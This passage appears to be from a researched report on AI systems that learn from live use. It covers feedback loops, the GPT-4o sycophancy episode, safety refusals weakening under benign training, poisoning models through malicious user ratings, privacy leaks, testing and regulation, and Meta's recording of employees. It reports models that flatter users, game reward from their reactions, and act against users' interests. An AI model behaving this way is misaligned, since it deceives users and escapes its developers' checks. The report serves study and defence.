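Simulations let researchers control the feedback and test the same model under different conditions. When Dong and colleagues ran a second round of the Microsoft puzzle-game experiments, models of all three sizes improved again. By the third round, the smallest model was also using about 30% less text to solve one of the games. The gains carried over to new maps of the same game, with little forgetting. However, the games were tiny (one used a three-by-three grid) and gave accurate results after every move, which few workplaces do.

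*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks, such as analysing a company's spreadsheets or running the code from a research paper. A small model worked through about 2,000 of them in order. After each one, a simulated user gave a single score and a comment, then moved on.

A low score shows that the result was bad but not what would have been better, so the researchers had the model attempt each task seven more times in copies of the original files. A frozen copy of the original model graded these attempts using a checklist based on the user's feedback. The model could then learn from the differences between its better and worse attempts without more input from the user.

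The table shows the results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, with all scores out of 100.

| Type of work | Average gain during use | New tasks of the same kind | Separate benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | +10.7 | 21.3 to 41.2 | 35.4 to 38.6 |
| Office work | +4.5 | 40.2 to 46.8 | 55.1 to 59.5 and 46.6 to 50.3 |

General abilities, including mathematics and scientific knowledge, did not decline. Simpler methods did worse. Training only on the original attempts raised scores by 5.6 points during AI research tasks but lowered them by 0.4 during office work. A method that turned feedback into written skills, without changing the model's weights, lowered scores during use for both types of work, partly because small models often failed to read or follow the instructions.

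The simulated user had a detailed marking guide, which makes its feedback better than most real feedback. The researchers also gave the model misleading feedback 80% of the time, and it still performed better after training than the untrained version. That is encouraging, but the test lasted only 20 training steps.

### A small model over many months

Longer experiments produced less encouraging results. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of a small model learning on the job, most lasting from about two weeks to a year. In most, the model handled 30 requests a day in an artificial online shop. Each night it trained a small set of extra weights on the attempts accepted by a judge, which Kongsilp varied.

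When the judge was told whether each attempt had succeeded, the model's average score on new shopping tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved almost as quickly but then got worse. Five of these self-judging simulations, in which the model also received the user's comments, ran for a year, and their average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and fell to 5 by the end of the year.

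Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge success from the user's reactions. One version treated politeness as approval. In one case, the agent bought nothing, and the user thanked it for trying and left. The judge gave this the highest possible score. Three of the five simulations using this version collapsed after the first night and never recovered.

A stricter version accepted an attempt only if the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five simulations stayed close to the perfect judge's results for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 under the perfect judge. By day 60, the scores of those four simulations had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were correct. Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

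Customer service was harder still, because the simulated customers could not see the company's database and so thanked the agent for work it had not done properly. Of the attempts the agent learned from, 80% were failures. The larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 23% of test tasks before this training and 4% after.

Correct lessons could also make a model worse at other tasks. With a perfect judge, the same model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline requests but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom requests, which it never practised. These results come from only three simulations per condition. The comparison between judges in the shop is also imperfect, because the other judges allowed second attempts at failed tasks and the perfect judge did not.

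### Are the gains large, general or compounding?

The largest improvements came from models that began by failing at something simple. Kongsilp's model initially completed a purchase in 19% of test tasks, and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After two weeks with a perfect judge, it completed a purchase in 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to press the button that completes the purchase. A more capable model would already know how to do that, so it would have less to gain.

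Airbnb's results give this some support. Zhao and colleagues found consistent gains when they repeated their method on small and medium-sized models, but mixed effects on helpfulness at 70 billion weights. Cursor's gains of a few per cent therefore probably better indicate how much live use would improve a strong model, though none of these systems is a leading laboratory's main model.

The gains were also fairly narrow. In the AI research experiment, the model improved by almost 20 points on new tasks similar to those it had practised, but by only about 3 on a separate benchmark in the same field. Tencent's outside users benefited about as much as its own staff, but both groups used the tool for the same job. None of these studies showed that learning one occupation makes a model better at another, and Kongsilp's telecom result suggests that it can make a small model worse.

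There is little evidence so far that improvements compound. Kongsilp ran one simulation with a perfect judge for a full year. The model's score rose from 15 to 64 in the first two weeks, then stayed between 55 and 64. This looks like a loop whose gains fade, although there may have been little more to learn from the shop. The puzzle-game models kept improving, but for only a few rounds, and Tencent's progress depended on its engineers. Cursor could provide much better evidence by publishing how much each of several hundred versions improved on the one before.

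## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its users' reactions?

People approve of an answer partly because it is good and partly because it is pleasant to hear, and often they can't check whether it is right. A model trained on approval gets better at whatever earns approval, including things that don't make its work any better.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to judge their business plans, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a serious flaw. When the chatbot praises a sound plan, 90% of users give it a thumbs-up. When a plan is flawed, 50% give a thumbs-up if the chatbot points out the flaw, and 80% if it praises the plan.

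| What the chatbot does with flawed plans | Thumbs-ups | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Points out every flaw | 54 + 20 = 74 | 100 |
| Points out half of the flaws | 54 + 10 + 16 = 80 | 80 |
| Praises every plan | 54 + 32 = 86 | 60 |

Training on thumbs-ups pushes the chatbot towards the bottom row. This is bias rather than noise, so collecting more of them would not help.

Companies therefore combine approval with other signals, but a modest change in the weighting can reverse what the chatbot learns. Suppose thumbs-ups make up 70% of the reward and an accurate check of the verdict makes up 30%. For a flawed plan, pointing out the flaw earns an average of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, while praise earns 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the chatbot learns to be honest. If thumbs-ups make up 80% instead, honesty earns 0.60 and praise earns 0.64, so the chatbot learns to flatter.

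### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the term researchers use for telling users what they want to hear.

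OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test that separates these effects, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

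The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. That was weak reassurance, because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-ups, which the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

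The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B test results look good, and to giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

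### How much flattery comes from approval?

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers already suspected that training a model on approval could make it sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an older experiment in which optimising Claude 2 more strongly for predicted human preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that this increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers, as they are for the flawed business plans.

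Newer evidence suggests that approval is only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of their training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers, before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A company therefore can't prevent flattery just by ignoring its users' ratings. However, the preference training used prepared sets of better and worse answers, and thumbs-ups from a live product may have a stronger effect.

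Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly retrained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did so. The exception was version 12. Before its release, a reward model (a program that predicts which reply people will prefer) trained on users' conversations rated it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, which was unusually high. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, rated it higher in only 43.7%. After release, Meta's measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%.

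Version 12 had learned to write replies that the reward model rated more highly than users did. Meta now tries to keep that win rate below 65% and treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. These precautions protect engagement, which is an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot is good for someone. Meta also found users' reactions so noisy that it relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

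Interpreting users' reactions better would help, but it is difficult. Kongsilp had a model with 32 billion weights write examples of polite dissatisfaction and sarcasm. When the same model classified them, it labelled about half of each as approval. Even perfect interpretation could not recover information the user didn't have, as in Kongsilp's customer-service simulations.

An agent can also learn to seek approval without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave leading models records of past cases that showed which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of 40 test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated an action that had earned good feedback before, even though it was now against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and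 suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these records by hand to test for the problem, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

### Safety training wears off

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Later training can weaken those refusals even when all the new examples are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that as few as 100 examples are sometimes enough. The model still seems able to identify dangerous requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 retrained models and finds that their internal calculations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but that this distinction leads to refusal less often.

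Self-distillation, which best preserved old skills in the earlier tests on small models, can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model with 14 billion weights on its own responses to 20 harmful requests. The model initially handled all 20 safely, and a simulated user praised it for refusing. Yet its compliance rate on a separate set of 440 harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 64%. When the only feedback was the word "Excellent", compliance reached 97%. Performance on control tasks such as mathematics still held up, so a company that tested only the model's skills would have missed the change.

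These figures come from the point in training when the model was most harmful. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, which is reassuring for most products. But the researchers could select harmless requests that did have it, so checking that each training example looks harmless is not enough to prevent it.

Notes and written skills cause a milder version of the same problem. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents save lessons from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven models tested became less safe. With GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful web requests rose from 37% to 51%. Adding the same amount of ordinary instruction text raised it only to 38%, so the content of the lessons was responsible. The lessons were mostly about how to get things done, with little about when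 to stop. Saving examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they then refused some harmless requests too.

The size of the effect varies widely. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it collected strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) refined agents' written skills over 100 steps, using feedback only from harmless tasks. Success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action rose by 4.9.

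### Malicious feedback

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary users could teach a model a false claim just by prompting it and rating its answers. They used open models with about 7 billion weights and mixed 200 malicious ratings into a set of 2,000. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the models went from choosing the false claim 5% of the time to choosing it 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the method. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

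In these experiments, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, so having many honest users may not protect a large company from a few malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose a piece of false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any attack. The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the invented animal appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was more worrying, since the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tests after the smaller attack. Commercial systems may filter out suspicious ratings, but the researchers could not test this.

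### Private information

A company that trains a shared model on its customers' work also risks giving one customer's information to another. *TRAP* (2026) explains that a model trained on medical records can learn how doctors reach a diagnosis, but can also memorise a particular patient's diagnosis and reveal it to someone who asks in the right way. Testing for this once is not enough because, as *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) points out, later updates can change whether memorised information is recoverable, and failing to extract a secret does not prove the model has lost it.

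Agents that rewrite their own instructions can leak information without any training. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants access to a fictional person's email, health records and finances. After ordinary requests to be more thorough or efficient, the assistants adopted habits that they later applied in the wrong place, for example by including private details in a message to someone who did not need them. Copies that could not change themselves handled the same tasks safely. The researchers searched for cases like these, so the study shows that such leaks can happen but not how common they are. The study also covers only one person's information reaching the wrong recipient, and none of these studies measures how often live products leak information between customers.

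### Lost skills

Meta's chat characters show that a model can get worse at some tasks when its developers optimise it for something else. By the last version before the public launch, the model's score had fallen from 68.0% to 50.5% on a hard mathematics test and from 86.0% to 66.6% on one of two coding tests. Its score on easier mathematics fell much less, from 95.1% to 92.3%. Meta could reasonably accept these losses in a product for casual conversation, but they would be a serious problem if the same model also had to do people's accounts.

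Learning only from successes can narrow a model further. In Kongsilp's customer-service simulations, about three quarters of the correct examples came from airline requests, because the small models were already best at those. There were more than twice as many retail tasks, but the models succeeded at few of them and so had little to learn from. A company could reduce this problem by balancing the examples across kinds of work.

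### Testing a model that changes every day

The results of a model's safety tests stop being valid when its weights change, so a company that updates its model every day is soon relying on results for a version no longer in use.

In the August 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that many proposals for regulating AI are undermined if a model learns every day from millions of sessions. These proposals assume that a company finishes training a model and then releases it, but with daily learning there is no longer a point between training and release at which to inspect the model. Patel suggests that if governments want safety evaluations, they should inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly. Patel also thinks it would be a mistake to settle on a regulatory system now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone ten, and the rules could entrench an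 outdated approach.

Patel is right that one test before the first release isn't enough, but periodic inspections would also miss a lot. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days, so an inspector visiting one day each quarter would have had roughly a one in 18 chance of seeing it. Damage can also happen overnight. Of the 20 online-shop simulations that used Kongsilp's separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less out of 100.

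Even with daily updates, a company can test each new version before it replaces the old one. Cursor already does this within its five-hour cycle, although Composer still learned to game its score from users' reactions. After its experience with GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The tests need to cover safety as well as capability. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends evaluating the two separately, since an update can improve one while weakening the other.

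The tests should also compare each version with a fixed earlier one. Suppose every daily update makes a model 0.2 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the test can detect only differences of at least 2 points. Every update passes when compared with the previous day's version, yet after 30 days the model is 6 points worse. A comparison with the original would reveal the problem on day 10.

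Automated tests can miss problems, as they did when GPT-4o passed them. Experts can complement these tests by probing a model for new kinds of misbehavior. This may take days or weeks, which is too slow for daily updates but would suit Patel's monthly inspections. Companies can also use safeguards that stay the same while the model changes. For example, Zhang and colleagues added a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It cut the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 percentage points across three tests, and the agents kept some of the benefit of their new skills.

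Commercial pressure is a reason to make such tests compulsory. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it to the public. If models learned mainly from use, a company that waited that long would lose four months of learning, so it would be tempted to shorten its testing.

The EU AI Act allows for systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes the system learns after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs. Under separate rules, providers of the most powerful general-purpose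 models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. According to the Act's introductory text, they should keep doing so throughout a model's life.

The exception for planned changes doesn't fit learning from users well. A company can decide in advance how often it will update a model, which data it will use and which tests each version must pass, but it can't know what the model will learn. Patel's concern about outdated rules is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker objection to a law that requires companies to test every update and lets regulators revise the tests.

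## How are companies recording human work to train AI?

Users' reactions can show a company that its AI made a mistake, but they rarely show how a skilled person would have done the work. Some companies are trying to get that information by recording people on the job or paying experts to produce training data.

### Why companies want recordings

A manual for the packaging wholesaler's clerks might tell them to check deliveries before offering credit. It probably won't explain which screen to open, what to search for or what to do when the search finds nothing. Most text about work similarly describes a job or presents the finished result, but leaves out the steps in between because human readers can work them out or ask a colleague.

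Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, complained in 2024 that nobody had a ready supply of valuable data for training agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes him calling the lack of data the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities developers wanted. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and put Wang in charge of its new superintelligence team.

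Recordings of people are most useful where an AI system can't yet learn from its own work. Kongsilp's customer-service agents, for example, learned little about retail requests because they rarely completed one. A recording of a competent person doing the task gives developers a successful example from the start.

### How a recording becomes training data

Suppose the wholesaler records a clerk who handles the bakery's complaint correctly. Software saves screenshots along with each click and keystroke. The developers remove passwords and private messages, split the recording into tasks, and pair each screenshot with the clerk's next action.

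| On the screen | The clerk's next action |
|---|---|
| The bakery's email about 20 missing boxes | Copies the order number |
| The order for 120 boxes | Opens the linked deliveries |
| A delivery note for 100 boxes | Looks for a second delivery |
| A note for 20 boxes, dated the next day | Attaches both notes to a reply |

Each row is a training example, from which the model learns to predict the clerk's next action given the screen and the earlier steps. Researchers call this imitation learning. It works much like pretraining, except that the model predicts actions instead of words. The third row is the valuable one because the wholesaler's AI agent gave away £60 by stopping at that point.

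Imitation alone tends to be unreliable on long tasks. If a task takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only about 45% of attempts. A mistake can also take the model to a screen that the recordings don't cover, because competent clerks seldom reach it.

After training a model to imitate people, developers can therefore have it practice. They build a working copy of the wholesaler's software, fill it with invented customers and let the model attempt disputes whose correct answers they know. A program scores each attempt, perhaps by checking whether the credit matches the goods that were actually missing, and the developers use the scores for reinforcement learning (RL). A simulated task with an automatic grader is called an RL environment. Recordings also help developers choose what to simulate, because they show which tasks people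 actually do.

Recordings also leave out important information. If a clerk looks at an email for 30 seconds and then refuses a credit, the recording shows the delay, but not that the clerk suspected the customer was bluffing or whether the refusal was right.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented attempt to record a large office workforce is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which the company told its US employees about on 21 April 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the initiative's software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally took screenshots. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* lists Gmail and the programming tool VS Code among the monitored apps.

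The stated purpose was to make Meta's models better at basic computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Meta said it would use the data only for training and not to assess anyone's performance. In a separate memo, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a larger aim, in which agents would do most of the work while employees directed and corrected them, and the agents would learn from each correction.

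When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a company laptop. That same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

In May, an employee analysed the software and found that it also had access to code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. The employee warned that this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model" of an office worker's job, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters. Meta disputed the analysis. But it acknowledged that the tool could capture emails and chats that colleagues outside the US sent to American staff, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026).

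More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, warning that collecting the data created a risk of breaches. In early June Meta made some concessions, letting employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowing some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

The petition's warning soon proved correct. On 18 June a worker discovered that employees across the company could open data from the programme. Meta's first fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes an internal notice that covered 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale where 0 is the most severe, according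 to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and it suspended the programme on 22 June.

In an interview covered in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*, Bosworth later said that a researcher had put the data in the wrong place. He also said the programme had been collecting too much similar data. Models need variety, and many similar recordings may teach them little more than one would. Bosworth gave this as the reason Meta had expanded its opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after the launch. Other reports date the change to about six weeks after, when the petition was already circulating, so the protest probably contributed too.

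If Bosworth is right about variety, the case for compulsory recording is weaker, because a few hundred volunteers from different occupations might provide more useful data than thousands of engineers doing similar work.

The programme was still suspended in September, by which time more than 1,800 people had signed the petition. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta had not permanently cancelled the programme and had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no further change as of late October.

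### Did Meta train a model on the recordings?

Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) describes them as training data for Meta's Muse Spark model. However, Muse Spark became available in the EU on 8 April, before Meta announced the recording to its staff. The programme had started inside Meta's AI unit earlier in the year, though.

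Meta could have used the recordings in later training. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Muse Spark, covers data collected up to June 2026. It lists public data, data from other companies, users' activity on Meta's services and data generated by AI. It doesn't mention recordings of employees, and Meta answered "No" to a question about any other sources. This is evidence that the recordings didn't play a large role, but it doesn't prove it, because the summary also says that "Meta personnel" helped curate and enrich the data. Meta hasn't published any measurement of how much the recordings improved a model.

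### "Skill distillation" at Amazon and in China

Caixin uses the term "skill distillation" for capturing employees' habits, decisions and methods to build an AI system that can do their jobs. A company collects and cleans the data, then trains and deploys a model, which the employee then supervises. Caixin reports that Amazon has invested heavily in this approach and captured employees' mouse movements and workflows.

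Companies can also use the messages and documents that workers already produce. In March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, built an agent called colleague.skill to preserve a team's knowledge. It imports data from the workplace apps Feishu and DingTalk, and can write weekly reports, carry out routine processes and review code. Within days, nearly 15,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some used it to turn a person's work into software that could replace them, which they called "refining colleagues", and this made Zhou uncomfortable.

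Allowing one use while preventing the other is hard. A file explaining how a departing clerk handled difficult customers would help either a human successor or an AI agent. One software executive told Caixin that companies were testing employee-data programmes in 2024 and by 2026 had moved on to replacing workers.

### Paying experts for their knowledge

AI companies can avoid some of these conflicts by paying people to create training data. Doctors, lawyers and bankers write tasks from their fields and grade the models' answers. Token Runner, citing the television programme 60 Minutes, puts typical pay at $20 to $200 an hour. Mercor, a platform for this work, says it pays out more than $2 million a day.

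At an average of $100 an hour, Mercor's payments would buy about 20,000 hours of work a day. A company that recorded 20,000 of its employees for eight hours each would collect 160,000 hours without paying any extra wages. But an hour of an expert's time is probably worth much more for training, because the expert can choose a difficult task, explain the reasoning and write a marking guide, while much of an ordinary working day is email and repeated clicks.

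Specialised knowledge increasingly seems to be the most valuable. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 people who trained its AI. The company said it no longer needed most of its generalists, but would recruit specialists faster.

The Information reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are also teaching models to use specialised software, such as Salesforce for managing customers, Zendesk for customer support and Cerner for health records.

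Meta also tried to use its own employees as expert trainers. It moved roughly 6,500 people into AI training roles, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026). TechSpot reports that some wrote software-engineering problems for training data. Employees called the reassignment "the draft". Six weeks later, Meta let them choose whether to continue.

Meta was already paying their salaries, but they couldn't do their usual work while they were training a model. Gergely's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* describes teams that lost engineers with critical knowledge of their systems.

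### Consent and confidentiality

American employers can record almost anything on a work computer. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers they are being monitored.

European law is much stricter. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that it would probably prohibit a programme like Meta's. German courts, for instance, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the employer suspects a serious crime. Song Xiaoran, a lawyer in China, told Caixin that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal management and requires their explicit permission. Song also said that employees can restrict how a company uses the data after they leave.

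An employee's consent may not be enough, because recordings also capture other people's information. Meta did not install its software in Europe, but a European's email could still appear on an American colleague's screen. The wholesaler's clerk can't consent on behalf of the bakery either. If the wholesaler's contracts allow it to use customers' data only for handling orders, training on the recording could break those contracts even if every clerk has agreed.

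Removing confidential information reduces this problem but can make the recording less useful. If a clerk refuses a credit because of the customer's payment history, and the developers have blacked out that history, the model can't learn the reason for the refusal. Many of the most valuable recordings from law firms and hospitals would lose useful information in this way.

### Why workers might hold back

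Employers have a reasonable case for recording work. They already pay for the work and own the computers, and they can't easily build agents for routine tasks without realistic examples. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees that AI learns by watching very intelligent people, and that Meta's staff were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors the company could hire. Employees could benefit too, if agents took over the tedious parts of their jobs.

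But recorded employees are teaching a machine to do their job, which they never agreed to do, and recording gives them no share of the money the machine brings in. Meta's staff had good reason to worry about being replaced. Gergely cites a Reuters investigation which found that executives had planned to shrink many teams by 60%, before they called off a second round of layoffs.

People who expect to train their own replacement have an incentive to keep their best methods to themselves. Platformer compares Meta's programme to Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers so that managers could standardise their jobs and give them to lower-paid workers. Just as factory workers could respond by slowing down, office workers could pause the recording before using a shortcut, or do the difficult thinking on paper.

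There are no reports that Meta's employees did this, but even honest use of the pause button biases the data. If people pause whenever they handle something sensitive, the recordings will contain very few examples of sensitive work, however many hours the company records.

Payment would give workers a reason to cooperate. Suppose an employee earning $80,000 a year thinks that sharing recordings raises the chance of losing their job by five percentage points, and that losing it would cost them a year's pay. The expected loss is $4,000, so the employee should want at least that much for the recordings.

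A company may be able to pay far less, because it can learn the same job from a colleague. One person's refusal then provides little protection, and each employee might accept $200 even if they would all be better off if everyone refused. This gives workers a reason to negotiate together, as Meta's petitioners tried to do.

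## Do the gains from wider use speed up or level off?

Whether the gains speed up or level off depends on how much a system learns from each additional task and how much more work it gets when it improves. Even if a system learns less from each additional task, it can keep improving faster if the amount of work grows quickly enough.

### Learning curves

Theodore Wright's aeroplane figures follow a power law. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the labour needed for the *N*th airframe is proportional to *N* to the power −1/3. The eighth airframe therefore takes half as much labour as the first, and the sixty-fourth takes a quarter. The first halving required seven more airframes, and the second required another 56. Irwin (1994) found a similar pattern in memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, with an average improvement of 20% for each doubling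 of output.

A learning curve does not prove that experience caused the improvement. What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, gives an example in which the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production. If total production also happened to double every two years, the data would look exactly like a 20% learning curve. Thompson (2012) writes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright himself was careful not to describe his results as a learning curve. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied production during the Second World War and attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time.

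AI products have the same problem. A company usually gains users while it is buying chips and improving its training methods, so a chart of errors against use would make all of the improvement look like the result of use.

The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted to explain such trends rather than just project them. In a 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, he called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance". Geanakoplos says that Arrow concluded from theories of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. On this view, the invoice agent would learn little more from ten thousand identical disputes about a second van than from the first one.

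### A simple model of the loop

Let *N* be the number of tasks a system has completed. Suppose its error rate falls as a power of *N*, and that it gets more work as its error rate falls:

error rate = *c* × *N*^(−*b*)

new tasks per month = *k* × (error rate)^(−*a*)

Here *b* measures how fast the system learns, *a* measures how strongly customers respond to fewer errors, and *c* and *k* are constants that set the scale. Putting the first equation into the second gives

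new tasks per month = *K* × *N*^(*ab*)

where *K* combines the two constants. Dividing both sides by *N* gives the growth rate of *N*, which is *K* × *N*^(*ab* − 1). There are three cases:

- If *ab* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as *N* rises. The formula reaches infinity after a finite time, which mathematicians call explosive growth.
- If *ab* equals 1, the growth rate is constant and *N* grows exponentially.
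- If *ab* is less than 1, the growth rate keeps falling. In the long run, *N* grows as time to the power 1/(1 − *ab*).

A similar condition decides whether AI research can speed itself up.

As an illustration, suppose *b* = 0.3, so that ten times the experience halves the error rate. That value is close to the figures for aeroplanes and memory chips, although those measure cost rather than errors. Suppose also that *a* = 2, so that halving the error rate brings in four times as much work. Then *ab* = 0.6, so *N* grows as time to the power 2.5 and errors fall as time to the power −0.75. Each halving of errors takes about two and a half times as long as the one before, because it needs ten times as much experience and the work arrives only four times as fast.

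Suppose an agent has completed 100,000 tasks, gets 16% of them wrong and starts out doing 100,000 a month. The table shows how long it takes to improve if its workload stays the same, grows as above, or grows to a limit of 1.6 million tasks a month. None of these numbers comes from a real product.

| Tasks completed | Error rate | Constant workload | Growing workload | Growing workload with a limit |
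|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 million | 4% | 8 years | 13 months | 13 months |
| 100 million | 2% | 83 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1 billion | 1% | 833 years | 8 years | 53 years |

The feedback loop makes a large difference even though *ab* is below 1. Use speeds up, so a company in this position could truthfully report rapid growth in customers and data even while its product improved more slowly each year.

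With *b* = 0.3, the loop would become explosive only if *a* were above 3.3, meaning that halving errors brought in more than ten times as much work. Growth that large is hard to achieve for a product that already has many customers, but more plausible for one that is just becoming reliable enough to use. If Lafond and colleagues' result also applied to AI and only half of the measured improvement came from experience, *b* would be about 0.15. Halving errors would then take about 100 times the experience, so it would have to bring in more than about 100 times as much work for the loop to become explosive.

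### What limited work and slow feedback do

The number of invoice disputes is limited. Once the agent handles all of them, *N* grows by the same amount each month and errors fall as time to the power −0.3, however strongly customers would otherwise respond to fewer errors.

The limit can nearly cancel the difference between an explosive loop and a slower one. With *a* = 4, *ab* is 1.2, and without the limit the formula reaches infinity after five months. With a limit of 1.6 million tasks a month, the same agent needs 64 months to complete 100 million tasks, compared with 70 months when *a* = 2. The explosive version reaches the limit much earlier, but after that it too can complete only 1.6 million tasks a month.

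A company can get around the limit by moving its agent into other kinds of work. But the agent will make many errors there at first unless its earlier lessons transfer, and the live-use studies so far have found little sign that they do.

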